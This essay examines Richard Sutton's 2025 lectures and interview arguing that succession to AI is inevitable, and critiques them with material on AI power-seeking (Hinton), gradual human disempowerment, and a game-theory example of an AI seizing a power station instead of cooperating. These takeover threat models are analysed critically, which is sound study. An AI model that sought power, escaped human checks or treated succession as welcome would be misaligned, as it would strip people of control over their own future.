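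Sutton's views on language models also drew attention. Patel published his interview with Sutton in September 2025 under a title about LLMs being a dead end, and they don't discuss succession until almost 54 minutes in. So many viewers responded that Patel made a second video, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025), which opens with a remark on how many thoughts they had. It had 109,300 views by the time the note-taking site Glasp copied its page. That is more than twenty times the livestream audience in Singapore, though the livestream figure leaves out everyone who watched later. Some people who came to the interview for the argument about language models must have stayed long enough to hear the discussion of succession.

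The timing is also evidence against a large direct effect. The prize drew a lot of coverage in March 2025, but that coverage barely mentioned succession. Patel's interview and Price's essay came about seven months later, within two weeks of each other. If the award had made editors curious about Sutton's other views, the spring coverage would probably have discussed them more.

Still, the prize could have drawn attention to Sutton's views on succession indirectly. It may have brought him more invitations to lecture, and so more chances to mention succession. It may also have made his attack on LLMs newsworthy, since "Turing Award winner calls ChatGPT a dead end" is a better headline than the same claim from a professor in Edmonton. The interview that followed from such headlines also covered his other views. On this account, the prize and the quarrel over LLMs together explain the attention.

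Counting articles before and after March 2025 could not show whether the award drew more attention to Sutton's views. Suppose newspapers had published 10 articles on Sutton and succession in the two years before the award and 30 in the two years after. The 20 extra articles might be due to the prize, Patel's interview with Sutton, the general rise in interest in AI, or Sutton giving more talks.

A comparison with someone like Jürgen Schmidhuber would help more, because he holds similar views about humanity's place and did not win in 2025. If articles about his views had gone from 10 to 25 over the same period, general interest would account for about 15 of Sutton's extra 20. The other 5 would be due to the prize or to something else specific to Sutton, such as his campaign against LLMs. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have collected the real ones. The evidence is thin, but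 it suggests that the prize had a modest effect and that most of the attention to succession came from the argument about LLMs and a wider interest in people who think as he does.

### Authority outside one's field

Landymore calls Sutton the "distinguished advocate" of the cheerful apocalyptics and mentions the prize in the same sentence. This implies that the view deserves more notice, or more alarm, because of who holds it. One Slashdot commenter instead thought people with such views deserved a Darwin Award, a joke prize for those who improve the gene pool by removing themselves from it.

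The Turing Award is a good reason to pay attention to Sutton's views. He trains researchers, advises an institute and starts companies, so what he wants may influence what people build, even if all his opinions about society are mistaken.

The Turing Award is a poor reason to believe Sutton about AI's dangers, because its winners contradict one another. Hinton and Bengio have signed public warnings about AI. LeCun, who shared their award, argued against Bengio in the Munk Debate, and Barto, who shared Sutton's, thinks Sutton is too relaxed. If winning made someone a reliable judge of these risks, the winners ought to agree more. A reader who wanted to defer to laureates would still need to look at the arguments to choose among them.

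The Turing Award adds the most weight to Sutton's technical claims, such as his claim that today's networks lose the ability to learn. It does not make him an expert on treaties, chip supplies or how well countries can monitor each other, all of which any ban would depend on. It also does not give him special authority on whether people should welcome succession.

On the day of the award, both winners criticised President Trump's proposed cuts to federal research funding, which Barto called "wrong and a tragedy". They could speak with authority on this political question because their own experience bears directly on whether such grants are worth making. In the late 1970s, the United States Air Force and then the National Science Foundation paid for five years of work at Massachusetts. The funders expected little more than a report, but the work produced modern reinforcement learning.

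Sutton's experience is also relevant to alignment, though it doesn't obviously support his conclusion. Few people know better than he does how arbitrary an agent's reward is, which could equally be a reason to worry.

Sutton also has a stake in the matter. In Shanghai he said that the people who stoke fear of AI are those who "benefit from it". Some of them may, but people who build AI benefit when the public is calm, and Sutton had told BetaKit that he was worried about his field's reputation. These interests don't make either camp wrong, but they are reasons to check the arguments of both, and Sutton's Turing Award doesn't change that.

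On the day of the award, Amii released a video, Sutton and Linke's *TURING AWARD WINNER Richard S. Sutton in Conversation with Cam Linke* (2025). Its full title includes both the prize, in capitals, and Sutton's remark that science has no authorities. In the profile that Amii published alongside the video, he adds that nobody needs permission to question things. By that principle, a computer scientist is free to talk about ethics, and anyone can contradict him.

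The organisers of the Beijing forum asked Sutton how people should live in the age of AI, which is a broad question for an expert on learning algorithms. They handled this well by also asking Xiang, who directs a Max Planck institute for social anthropology and has spent his career studying how people live. Xiang thanked Sutton for a clear and excellent talk and said that he strongly disagreed with it.

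## The 2025 lectures on decentralised cooperation and the ages of the universe

In the months after the Turing Award, Sutton gave much the same lecture to four audiences. He spoke at Amii's Upper Bound conference in Edmonton in May 2025, then at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the National University of Singapore. In September he spoke by video link to the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a finance and technology event in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global voices gather in Shanghai as Inclusion Conference opens* (2025).

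The lecture had scientific, political and philosophical parts. The scientific part came from "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a paper Sutton wrote with David Silver, as Amii notes. The paper mainly argues that human data can improve AI only up to a point, and that future systems will have to learn from their own experience. The political and philosophical parts bear more directly on succession. In them, Sutton argued that people should cooperate with AIs instead of controlling them centrally, and that AI is opening a new age in the history of the universe.

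### Controlling AI and controlling people

In Edmonton, Sutton cited calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power as examples of centralised control. Hemmadi (2025), in *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, reports that he attributed all three to fear and likened them to attempts to control populations, such as speech restrictions and tariffs. In Beijing, he traced both kinds of control to an "us versus them" mentality, according to a summary by the blogger yfgit2012. He also warned there that central control can make institutions authoritarian and rigid, which undermines cooperation.

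In Singapore, the moderator, Bryan Low, raised the view that safety requires developing AI behind closed doors. Sutton acknowledged "countervailing intuitions" about how to manage AI but added, according to NUS News, that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control".

His alternative is decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to mutual benefit (Ground News, *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, 2025). He seems to have developed the idea furthest in Shanghai. Jin and Yang (2025), of the Xinmin Evening News, report that he said an economy works best when people have different goals and abilities. Li Wenyao (2025), of the Chinese news site Huanqiu, reports that Sutton called language and money human superpowers of cooperation, and said that markets and governments both encourage cooperation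 and punish those who disrupt it. He admitted that cooperation is not always possible, but wanted people to seek it and build institutions for it.

Sutton is right that cooperation doesn't require a common purpose. A baker who wants to sell bread and a dentist who wants breakfast can deal with each other for forty years without sharing any other goals. If safety required every AI to share one complete set of human goals, it would probably be hopeless, and the economy is good evidence that people can live without such agreement. But the baker and the dentist do agree on a few things, such as not destroying each other's property for profit. Much of what people want from an aligned AI is a minimum of this kind, and an AI that lacked it would be a bad neighbour, however different and interesting its other goals were.

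The comparison between controlling AI and controlling people conflates restricting the companies that build AI with restricting AI systems themselves. A pause or a safety requirement restricts the companies. Because companies consist of people, these measures do control people, as a tariff does. But most people accept some control over what others may do to them, which is why pilots need licences and inspectors visit restaurant kitchens. Restricting an AI system wrongs it only if it has interests that count.

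Fear isn't always a bad reason for a rule, either. Fire regulations exist because people are afraid of burning to death.

Sutton's list of helpful institutions includes governments that punish disruption, so he accepts some central control. His disagreement with people who want safety rules is over which controls help. Requiring powerful systems to be tested before release might well help, just as independent audits make strangers more willing to deal with a company. Safety measures can also be decentralised. Courts can award damages, insurers can refuse cover, and several competing organisations can test the same system.

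At the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, four days after the Shanghai lecture, Sutton was much less willing to consider rules. The Bulgarian news agency BTA's report *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025) quotes him as saying that it was "far too early for regulation about AI" and that he wanted "permissionless innovation". He described his views as libertarian. If people want someone in control, he asked, who will it be? He suggested that it might be the United States government, and perhaps Donald Trump.

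Anyone who proposes a powerful regulator should have an answer to that question. But without a regulator, the decisions fall to the few companies that can afford the most computing power, and voters can't remove their directors.

### What stronger AIs would need from people

Human cooperation depends a good deal on law and on people needing one another and having roughly equal power. None of these would be secure if AIs became much stronger than humans.

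Two parties can need each other even when one is much more capable. Suppose an AI can produce 60 designs or 20 repairs in an hour, while a mechanic can produce 1 design or 2 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 3 designs for every repair it makes, so it gains by trading the mechanic 2 designs for each repair. The mechanic gains too, getting 4 designs for an hour of repairs instead of making 1. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it supports Sutton's claim that differences in ability are good for cooperation.

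The calculation assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If anybody can run another copy of it for $5 an hour, a repair costs 25 cents, and nobody will pay the mechanic more than 50 cents an hour. The two could still trade, but the mechanic would starve. The mechanic also uses land and electricity that could support more copies, so a powerful AI with no regard for people might gain more by taking them than by trading for them.

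Weak people can bargain if they are useful to the strong, but otherwise they depend on the restraint of the strong. In 1751 the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, so feeble in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thought humans should treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could own no property. He took the case to show that justice depends on rough equality. He was right that the creatures could not enforce any rights, even if they had them, as many philosophers would argue.

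In Sutton's future, ordinary humans might be in much the same position. He told the Shanghai audience that power and resources flow to the most intelligent agents, which is hard to reconcile with a world in which nobody dominates. If power does flow that way, it will stay widely spread only among agents of similar intelligence. Decentralised cooperation might then work well among AIs but leave people out.

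In Heidelberg, Sutton gave nations, coral reefs and jungles as models for a world without a dominant force. A reef has no ruler, but other fish eat most of the young fish on it. Nations are a better model for his purpose. Iceland has had no army since it became a republic in 1944, and nobody has conquered it, partly because stronger countries would object. Humans might similarly survive among AIs that kept one another in check.

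But strong powers can also cooperate at a weak one's expense. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland among themselves, and it did not exist as a state for the next 123 years. The three were rivals with different goals and no authority above them, and they cooperated to their mutual benefit, so the partition was decentralised cooperation by Sutton's definition.

The law might still protect people for a while after they and AIs stop being equals. AIs would probably want contracts and courts for their dealings with each other, and they might find it easier to leave people's existing rights alone than to write a new system that excludes them. But courts protect the weak only as long as somebody strong enforces their rulings, and the AIs would decide whether to keep enforcing them.

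One remark in Sutton's interview with Patel makes a lasting balance among AIs more plausible. Patel suggested that an AI could send out many copies of itself to learn different things and then absorb what they learned. Sutton thought corruption would be a serious obstacle, because knowledge from outside could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that might change or destroy the mind that absorbed it. If so, it would be risky for one AI to absorb all the others, and there might always be several. This is a good reason to doubt that a single machine would take over everything, but it also means that even copies of the same mind would have cause to distrust one another, so Sutton can't assume that AIs will naturally cooperate.

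### Making cooperation rational

Sutton proposed addressing these dangers by changing the AIs' surroundings instead of the AIs themselves. "We ought to change the world in which they live," he told his audience in Singapore. He said that people who grow up where cooperation is irrational do not cooperate, and he wanted a world in which AIs would find cooperation natural.

Game theory gives this idea some support. Suppose an AI and a town trade every week, and the AI gains 3 points whenever both keep their side of the deal. If it cheats, it gains 5 points that week, but the town then refuses to trade properly and the AI gets only 1 point a week. Over ten weeks, honest dealing earns 30 points and cheating in the first week earns 14, so an AI that cared only about points would keep its side of the deal.

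Honesty is rational for the AI in this example only because the town refuses to cooperate with a cheat. If the AI could seize the power station and collect 5 points every week whatever the town did, it would earn 50 points by cheating, and honesty would be irrational. To keep cooperation rational, people would need to be able to withhold something the AI wants, such as electricity, computing power or access to markets. Restricting computing power was one of the measures Sutton objected to in Edmonton.

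Geoffrey Hinton expects the second case. He says that power is useful for almost any purpose, so a system cleverer than people will tend to seek it, and that people won't be able to stop systems much more intelligent than themselves. In remarks reported by Ottawa Business Journal, he concluded that people must find a way to keep such systems from wanting control. Hinton wants to change the AI because he doubts that anyone could keep its surroundings in order. Sutton's method might be enough for machines about as capable as people, but it looks much weaker for the superintelligence Hinton expects.

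Continual learning makes the difficulty worse. People brought up to be honest often stay honest when it no longer benefits them, but an agent that never stops adjusting its behaviour to reward, which is the kind Sutton wants to build, would be likely to notice when cooperation stopped benefiting it and learn to behave differently. The effects of a good upbringing would fade unless the agent also valued cooperation for its own sake.

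Sutton may disagree less with alignment researchers here than he thinks. In the diagram of reinforcement learning he showed in 2015, the agent's reward comes from its environment. Changing an AI's environment could therefore include changing its rewards, which is one of the main things alignment researchers try to do. He was also fairly receptive when Patel compared AIs to children and proposed teaching them integrity, so that they would be honest and refuse to do harm. Sutton first asked whether there are universal values everyone can agree on, but he then accepted that people try to teach their children general principles and did not object to trying the same with AI. An AI with those principles would be safer in every environment, including one that rewarded cheating.

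### Who profits from fear

In Shanghai, Sutton accused people of stoking fear for their own benefit, but neither Jin and Yang nor the Shanghai Municipal Government reports that he named them. He could have meant large AI companies, which might welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or campaigners who raise money by warning of disaster. Aidan Gomez, head of the Toronto AI company Cohere, made a related complaint on the day of Hinton's remarks, writing that "stoking existential fear of AI has served as a distraction".

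The charge doesn't fit Hinton very well, since he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

### From particles to design

The philosophical part of the lecture placed AI in a history of the universe. Sutton had charted a version of this history in 2015, starting with the Big Bang 14 billion years ago and putting the first replicators, things that copy themselves, at 3.7 billion years ago. The chart continued through sex, nervous systems, language and farming to computers, with a question mark for the date of AI. He called most of this stretch the age of replicators, because self-replicated things were the most prominent, and said that designed things would be the most prominent in the age of design.

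By 2025 Sutton divided the history of the universe into four ages. According to Li, he listed them in Shanghai as particles, stars, replicators and design. About two weeks later, in conversation with Patel, he began with dust rather than particles. "Particles" is the better word, because the first stars formed from gas and dust came later, largely from stars.

Sutton distinguishes replication from design by whether the maker understands what is made. People can make more intelligent beings by having children, he told Patel, but they don't know how the children's intelligence works. Somebody who designs a thing understands it, and can therefore change it in new ways and much faster. Humans have long designed tools and buildings, but he finds it special that they are now taking design to its limit by making AIs that can themselves design. Those AIs would design further AIs, and eventually there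 might be no replication at all.

Today's AI systems fit this scheme badly. Engineers design how a network learns, but training produces the billions of numbers that determine what it does, and nobody understands most of them. Anyone who has these numbers can copy the network exactly. By Sutton's own description, trained networks therefore belong with the replicators, because people can copy them but don't understand them.

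Sutton expects researchers to understand intelligence eventually, so he could say that the age of design has only just begun. But his preferred research method makes it doubtful that they would understand particular minds. In the 2015 slides he recommended designing "only general principles and general algorithms" and letting computation and data determine the rest. The builders of such an agent would understand how it learns, but they might know little about what it had learned.

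Replication is also unlikely to disappear. Successful designs get copied because running a good program a million times takes less effort than inventing a million programs. Designs that spread easily would become common whether or not they were the best, much as genes do, and some of the limitations Sutton associates with replicators would return.

"The age of design" can still be a useful name for a real change, but how the ages relate to each other remains open. A new age need not end whatever was prominent in the last one. Stars kept shining after life appeared, and bacteria are still thriving after four billion years. The sequence from dust through people to AI also reflects a judgement about what is worth noticing. Sutton described the age of replicators to Patel as the time when most of the "interesting" things were replicated, but by mass the universe is still mainly stars, gas and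 dark matter.

### Inevitable in English and Chinese

Critics often quote Sutton's statement that succession to AI is inevitable. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes it, as did Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* before the 2025 lectures. Sutton used this wording in his 2023 talk in Shanghai and returned to it at the Bund conference as the conclusion of a four-step argument.

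The Chinese reports of that lecture make the sentence harsher. Li and Jin and Yang both translate "succession" as *tidai*, which ordinarily means replacement. A Chinese reader would have understood that a Turing Award winner thinks AI will inevitably replace something or somebody, which is closer to the Vox headline than to what Sutton means by "succession".

The wording of Sutton's claim that AI is the next step also varies. Li gives it as the next step in the evolution of the universe, while Jin and Yang give it as the next step in the development of humanity. In Singapore, Sutton said in English that AI "is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe". In the abstract for his February 2026 lecture, he wrote more carefully that AI "can be viewed as" that step. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it gives people less reason to embrace the step, since they can also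 view the invention of printing or the hydrogen bomb as a step in the development of the universe.

### From "is" to "ought"

In Vox, the journalist Sigal Samuel and the philosopher Shannon Vallor object to this way of arguing because nobody has shown that the universe has a goal, and because a trend wouldn't give people a duty to help it along. The second point goes back to Hume, who observed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step.

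In his lecture, Sutton says that the universe has passed from particles to stars to life and is now passing to designed things, and he concludes that people should embrace the change. That conclusion doesn't follow without another premise, perhaps that whatever comes next in this sequence is good. The same premise is false of other sequences. For example, antibiotic-resistant bacteria are a predictable next step in evolution, but hospitals are right to fight them, even though the fight will never end.

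Sutton might defend the premise for his sequence by saying that each stage has been better than the last. A universe with people in it does seem better than one with only gas, but presumably because people can be happy, love each other and understand things. If so, the value lies in those lives, and AI continues the improvement only if a world with AI contains more of what made the earlier change good. The order of the ages doesn't show that it would, since a future full of brilliant designers that felt nothing would also be a new stage.

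Sutton told Patel that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. He then called that reason "human-centric" and proposed to "take the point of view of the universe" instead. The universe has no point of view, so this can only be a way of asking people to be impartial. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the same phrase in 1874 for the principle that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's. An impartial observer would count the AIs' interests, if they had any, along with those of eight billion humans. Impartiality is a good argument for including AIs in moral concern, but it doesn't make harm to people any less bad.

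### An invitation to pride

Some of what Sutton says about AI does not depend on the cosmic goal. He told Patel that people can regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or regard them as alien and be horrified. "It's our choice," he said, though he found it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. In Shanghai he similarly described AI as one of humanity's oldest quests, rather than a strange technology from outside.

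As an invitation, this doesn't depend on the universe having a purpose, and it is reasonable as far as it goes. Understanding how minds work would be one of humanity's greatest achievements, and anyone who contributed to it could be proud. But people can want to understand something without wanting to make a successor out of it, just as doctors study disease without wanting to create more of it.

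Calling AIs offspring doesn't make it safe to give them power. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of Nazis because they were kin. Sutton had wondered whether Patel was thinking of humans as Neanderthals who would give rise to a new group of people. Neanderthals were more relatives of modern humans than ancestors. The two groups interbred, and many people today carry a little Neanderthal DNA, but the Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago.

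If the attitude is a choice, someone who chooses horror hasn't made a mistake, and Sutton can't say that people *should* embrace AI without giving a further reason. Parents' pride in their children usually has such a reason. They are proud of a daughter who becomes a good surgeon, and would feel differently if she used her skill to poison her patients. Sutton would have to show that the AIs are likely to turn out well, which depends on how people build them and what behaviour they reward.

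Pride is also no more a reason to support Sutton's politics than anyone else's, since a town can be very proud of its new dam and still want an inspector to check the concrete.

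## The four-step argument for inevitable succession

Sutton leaves people free to feel proud or horrified about AI, but he doesn't think they can choose whether succession happens. He gave a four-step argument for this at the Bund conference in September 2025 and repeated it to Dwarkesh Patel soon afterwards. In Patel's transcript, published on 26 September, the steps are roughly these:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
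2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that leading power will pass to AIs or to augmented humans. "Put all that together and it's sort of inevitable," he said. He called the four claims "clear and sure to happen".

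Patel agreed with all four steps. His eleven-minute follow-up video about the interview, dated 4 October, has chapters on imitation and continual learning but none on succession. Listeners' comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast were also almost entirely about language models and how babies learn. The argument met little resistance, even though its premise about power already contains the word "inevitable".

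### Restraint without a world government

Sutton is right that nobody runs the world, but that alone doesn't make succession inevitable. Governments have restrained dangerous technology without a general agreement about how to run the world, so they may not need one to hold AI back.

In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water, although they disagreed about property, elections and the future of Berlin. France and China refused to sign, and China went on testing in the air until 1980. The treaty still greatly reduced new fallout, because the countries that had done most of the testing kept to it.

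A ban on superintelligence would be harder to keep than the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. That ban survived a few Chinese tests, but a single laboratory with a superintelligence might be enough to start a transfer of power. Cheating might also be harder to spot. Other countries can detect the radioactive traces of an explosion in the atmosphere, but the Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme in secret after signing the 1972 convention against such weapons.

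AI is somewhere between these two cases. Training the most capable models takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, and specialised chips, which few companies can make, so governments have something to control. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The US did this alone, but Anthropic had both models back in use by 1 July, so a state that can halt a model won't necessarily want to keep it halted for long.

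In November 2026 the United States also began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One country may therefore be able to slow another's laboratories without an agreement. But a government that slows its rivals to stay ahead has little wish to slow its own laboratories. Such rivalry supports Sutton's forecast better than the absence of a world government does.

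The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed this part of the argument in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*. He agreed with Sutton that people should think carefully about which futures to steer towards, but he did not accept that AI dominance is "our only option" or that humans will always be unable to coordinate. He didn't explain how humans would coordinate, but he didn't strictly need to, since Sutton is making a claim about the entire future and Mowshowitz is only denying that it is certain.

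Sutton's claim becomes more plausible over long periods. If handing over power is irreversible, a ban has to hold every year to prevent it. With a 1% chance of failure each year, the ban would have about a 63% chance of failing within a century and about a 95% chance within three centuries. But the yearly risk could change, so the long-run odds depend on whether restraint gets easier or harder with time. If better inspections halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total risk would never reach 2%.

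David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks coordination could become easier, but too late. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded a month before Patel published his, he said that people now have a lot of influence but coordinate badly. Later, AI may make coordination much easier, while people have less and less influence over what gets agreed. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that rival countries could build an AI that all of them could inspect and trust to enforce a treaty. Progress in AI might therefore undermine Sutton's premise that nobody can arrange things for the whole world.

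### Building it and using it

Sutton's prediction that researchers will figure out intelligence is stronger than his argument requires. Power could pass to machines that somebody can build but nobody understands, and engineers already build systems whose workings they can't explain. If Sutton replaced "researchers will figure out how intelligence works" with "somebody will build very intelligent machines", fewer people would disagree.

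However, the change would make his conclusion less comforting, because he expects the age of design to produce minds that people understand and can therefore alter. Without that understanding, humanity would be handing power to what Patel called "entities we don't fully understand".

There is no good reason to expect progress to end at the human level. The human brain is limited to about 20 watts of power and a size that fits through a birth canal. Elsewhere in Patel's interview, Sutton mentioned two ways in which machines could go further. First, DeepMind's AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by giving up human knowledge and learning only from experience, so it wasn't limited to what human players knew. Second, every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, but an AI could start with a copy of what another had already learned, which Sutton called "a huge savings". Even if no single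 machine were cleverer than the ablest person, a million copies of a machine as able as that person would outdo any human institution if they shared what they learned.

That establishes what is possible, while "they won't stop" is a prediction about what people will choose. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) borrows an image from Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. They choose twice, when they invent something and when they adopt it. For example, a society might build a superintelligence and use it to develop medicines, but keep it out of the army and the civil service.

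Jedlička complains that scenarios in which humans gradually lose control to AI include plenty of feedback that speeds the process up and none that slows it down, as though societies would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The same complaint applies to Sutton's argument, which leaves out the possibility that people will strike, pass laws or become too afraid to continue.

A country can decline to take a step towards succession, but its rivals may take it first. Duvenaud gives the example of eighteenth-century Prussia, where the elites didn't want an educated population. But armies with muskets were beating the old mixture of knights and badly armed peasants, and they needed soldiers with some schooling. The elites could have refused, but they gave way because a Prussia without such an army would have been conquered by countries that had one.

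Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about society can also change what it forecasts. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers who believe that a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. If officials and voters believe that succession is inevitable, they won't look for ways to prevent it, which will make it more likely. The forecast could also make succession less likely, because people who hear a famous scientist announce that machines will take over may organise to stop them.

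### Why would power follow intelligence?

The most intelligent people rarely rule. Presidents are seldom the best thinkers in their countries, and mathematicians rarely command armies. Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do votes, inheritance, money, charm, luck and a willingness to hurt others.

Duvenaud made a similar observation about the brilliant twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann, who "somehow didn't take over the Earth". But he concluded that a superintelligence would remove a protection people have had. In his view, they could safely let others become more powerful partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence, even when the differences seem large to them.

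Human dominance over chimpanzees looks like better evidence for Sutton, though it is doubtful how much of it comes from individual cleverness. In another part of the interview, Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how people hunt seals in the Arctic. Nobody could reason out how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat without poisoning anyone. People learned these skills over many generations and copied them from their elders. Humans owe much of their power to shared knowledge and to working in groups, and AIs that can copy what they know may be better at both. So AIs may well gain power, but a prediction of how much should consider how they share knowledge and cooperate as well as how clever each one is.

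Sutton's definition of intelligence, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, makes his inference look stronger than it is. Something extremely good at achieving goals ought to be good at acquiring money, energy and allies, since these are useful for almost any goal. But computation is only part of that ability, so a brilliant prisoner may achieve less than a dull guard because the guard has the keys.

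The goals also don't have to be the machine's own. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* pointed out that an intelligent servant is conceivable. If a superintelligent system earned its company a trillion dollars, the shareholders would be richer and the system would own nothing. The best chess programs can beat any human player, but they have no power.

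To get from intelligence to power, Sutton therefore needs either machines that pursue power for their own purposes or people who hand it to them. The same issue comes up in arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out one such argument in order to criticise it. That argument has a premise very like Sutton's, that superhuman AI could gradually come to control the future by accruing power and resources. It adds that most such systems would have bad goals and concludes that the future will very likely be bad. Someone who accepts Sutton's four claims has therefore accepted a good part of the case for fearing AI. Whether to fear it then depends mostly on the machines' goals, which none of the four claims covers.

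### The same drift as a catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a better explanation of how people could lose power. Duvenaud is a co-author, and the paper came out eight months before Patel's interview. It doesn't assume that any AI seeks power or that AI abilities jump suddenly. People could lose power just because machines become cheaper and better than them at nearly every job, including making decisions.

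A company that has people check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Investors will notice, and young people will have less reason to train for work that machines will soon take over. Good intentions may not keep people in charge. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that once machines perform surgery more safely than people, putting a human surgeon in charge will seem like bringing your child to work and letting them do the surgery.

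People who became replaceable would lose more than their jobs. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Businesses grow coffee and build houses for people largely because people earn wages and spend them. Governments also need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and clerks, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as evidence of what happens when governments need people less, since those governments can give their citizens less attention.

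The state could respond by taxing the machines and paying everybody an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. A company that grew rich on AI could also use its money to influence laws and public opinion, so people's loss of influence in one area would make losses in others more likely.

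This account is more convincing than Sutton's because it depends on people becoming replaceable, not on machines being more intelligent. It is consistent with von Neumann not taking over the world, because he didn't make anyone else unnecessary. It would also apply to machines that are merely competent, if there were enough of them. It leaves open whether a human or an AI ends up in charge, which Duvenaud thinks matters less than whether whoever is in charge needs ordinary people. He compares the change to the decline of the British monarchy, which kept its throne while the important decisions moved to Parliament and elsewhere.

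Sutton's prediction that conventional humans will be less important resembles the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People might stay rich in a fast-growing economy while having less and less say in what it produces. In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Sutton's four steps are consistent with either outcome.

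Kulveit and colleagues consider even the comfortable version an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the goals it chose. To prevent it, they propose measures such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AIs may own, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation in important industries. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs, the greater the temptation to evade it, and if only some countries adopt the rules, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

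They also admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. This is close to Sutton's view, but he tells people to accept the change and think positively about it, while they call for research and international coordination. The difficulty alone doesn't settle which advice is right. Nobody had ever eradicated a human disease when the Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox in 1958, yet the last natural case occurred in 1977, while the two superpowers were still Cold War rivals.

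### How certain can the conclusion be?

An argument with several uncertain steps is less certain than any one of them. Suppose there is a 95% chance that no dominant world authority appears. If none does, suppose there is a 90% chance that researchers work out intelligence, and if they do, a 90% chance that they go on to superintelligence. Finally, suppose that if they get that far there is an 80% chance that the most intelligent things gain the leading power. Then the chance that all four claims hold is:

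0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.62

These numbers are only an illustration, since Sutton gave Patel no figures. Most people would say that someone who held them believed every step, but that person should still see a 38% chance that the argument fails somewhere. To be 95% sure of the conclusion from this argument, they would have to be nearly 99% sure of each step. In 2015 Sutton put the chance of human-level AI at about 90%. If he still thinks so, the argument can't make him more than about 90% sure of its conclusion.

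The calculation can also understate the chance of succession, because it covers only one route. Power might pass to machines without any superintelligence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, or a world government might form and decide to hand over control. If there were a one-in-four chance of succession by another route in cases where Sutton's failed, the total probability would rise from 62% to about 71%. Refuting one of his steps therefore doesn't show that succession won't happen.

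Even so, a 71% probability would leave good reason to try to change the outcome, just as patients with a 29% chance of recovery usually go ahead with treatment.

### AIs or augmented humans

The words "or augmented humans" make Sutton's conclusion easier to defend but less informative, because two very different futures would both fulfill his forecast.

Writing was an early way of extending human abilities, and people who could read and write came to run almost every society. Nobody calls this the succession of humanity, because other people's children could learn to read too. Sutton's conclusion covers two outcomes that few people would feel the same about. Augmentation could spread as literacy did, making today's people and their grandchildren the successors, or so few people could afford it that the successors would be a small ruling class.

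It is also uncertain whether augmented humans could keep up. In the mid-2000s a chess player working with a program could beat the best programs playing alone. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. In his conversation with Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin predicted that people would similarly slow machines down at work and introduce errors that the machines would have to correct. If the most intelligent things get the power and have no human part, Sutton's reasoning suggests that augmented people would be temporary.

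He could reply that augmentation may go much further than a person using a computer. Someone who had replaced every slow part of their brain might think as fast as any AI. But it would then be hard to say whether a human had kept power or a machine with the same name had gradually replaced them.

### Whether to welcome it

Patel accepted the forecast, then pressed Sutton on how people should feel about it. He objected that kinship doesn't guarantee a good outcome, citing the Nazis as an example. He also said he was worried about how much power the new entities would get, and how fast.

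Sutton didn't address the comparison. He said that most of humanity has little influence on what happens anyway. Most people, he said, have no say in who controls the atom bombs, and even as a citizen he often feels that nation states are out of control.

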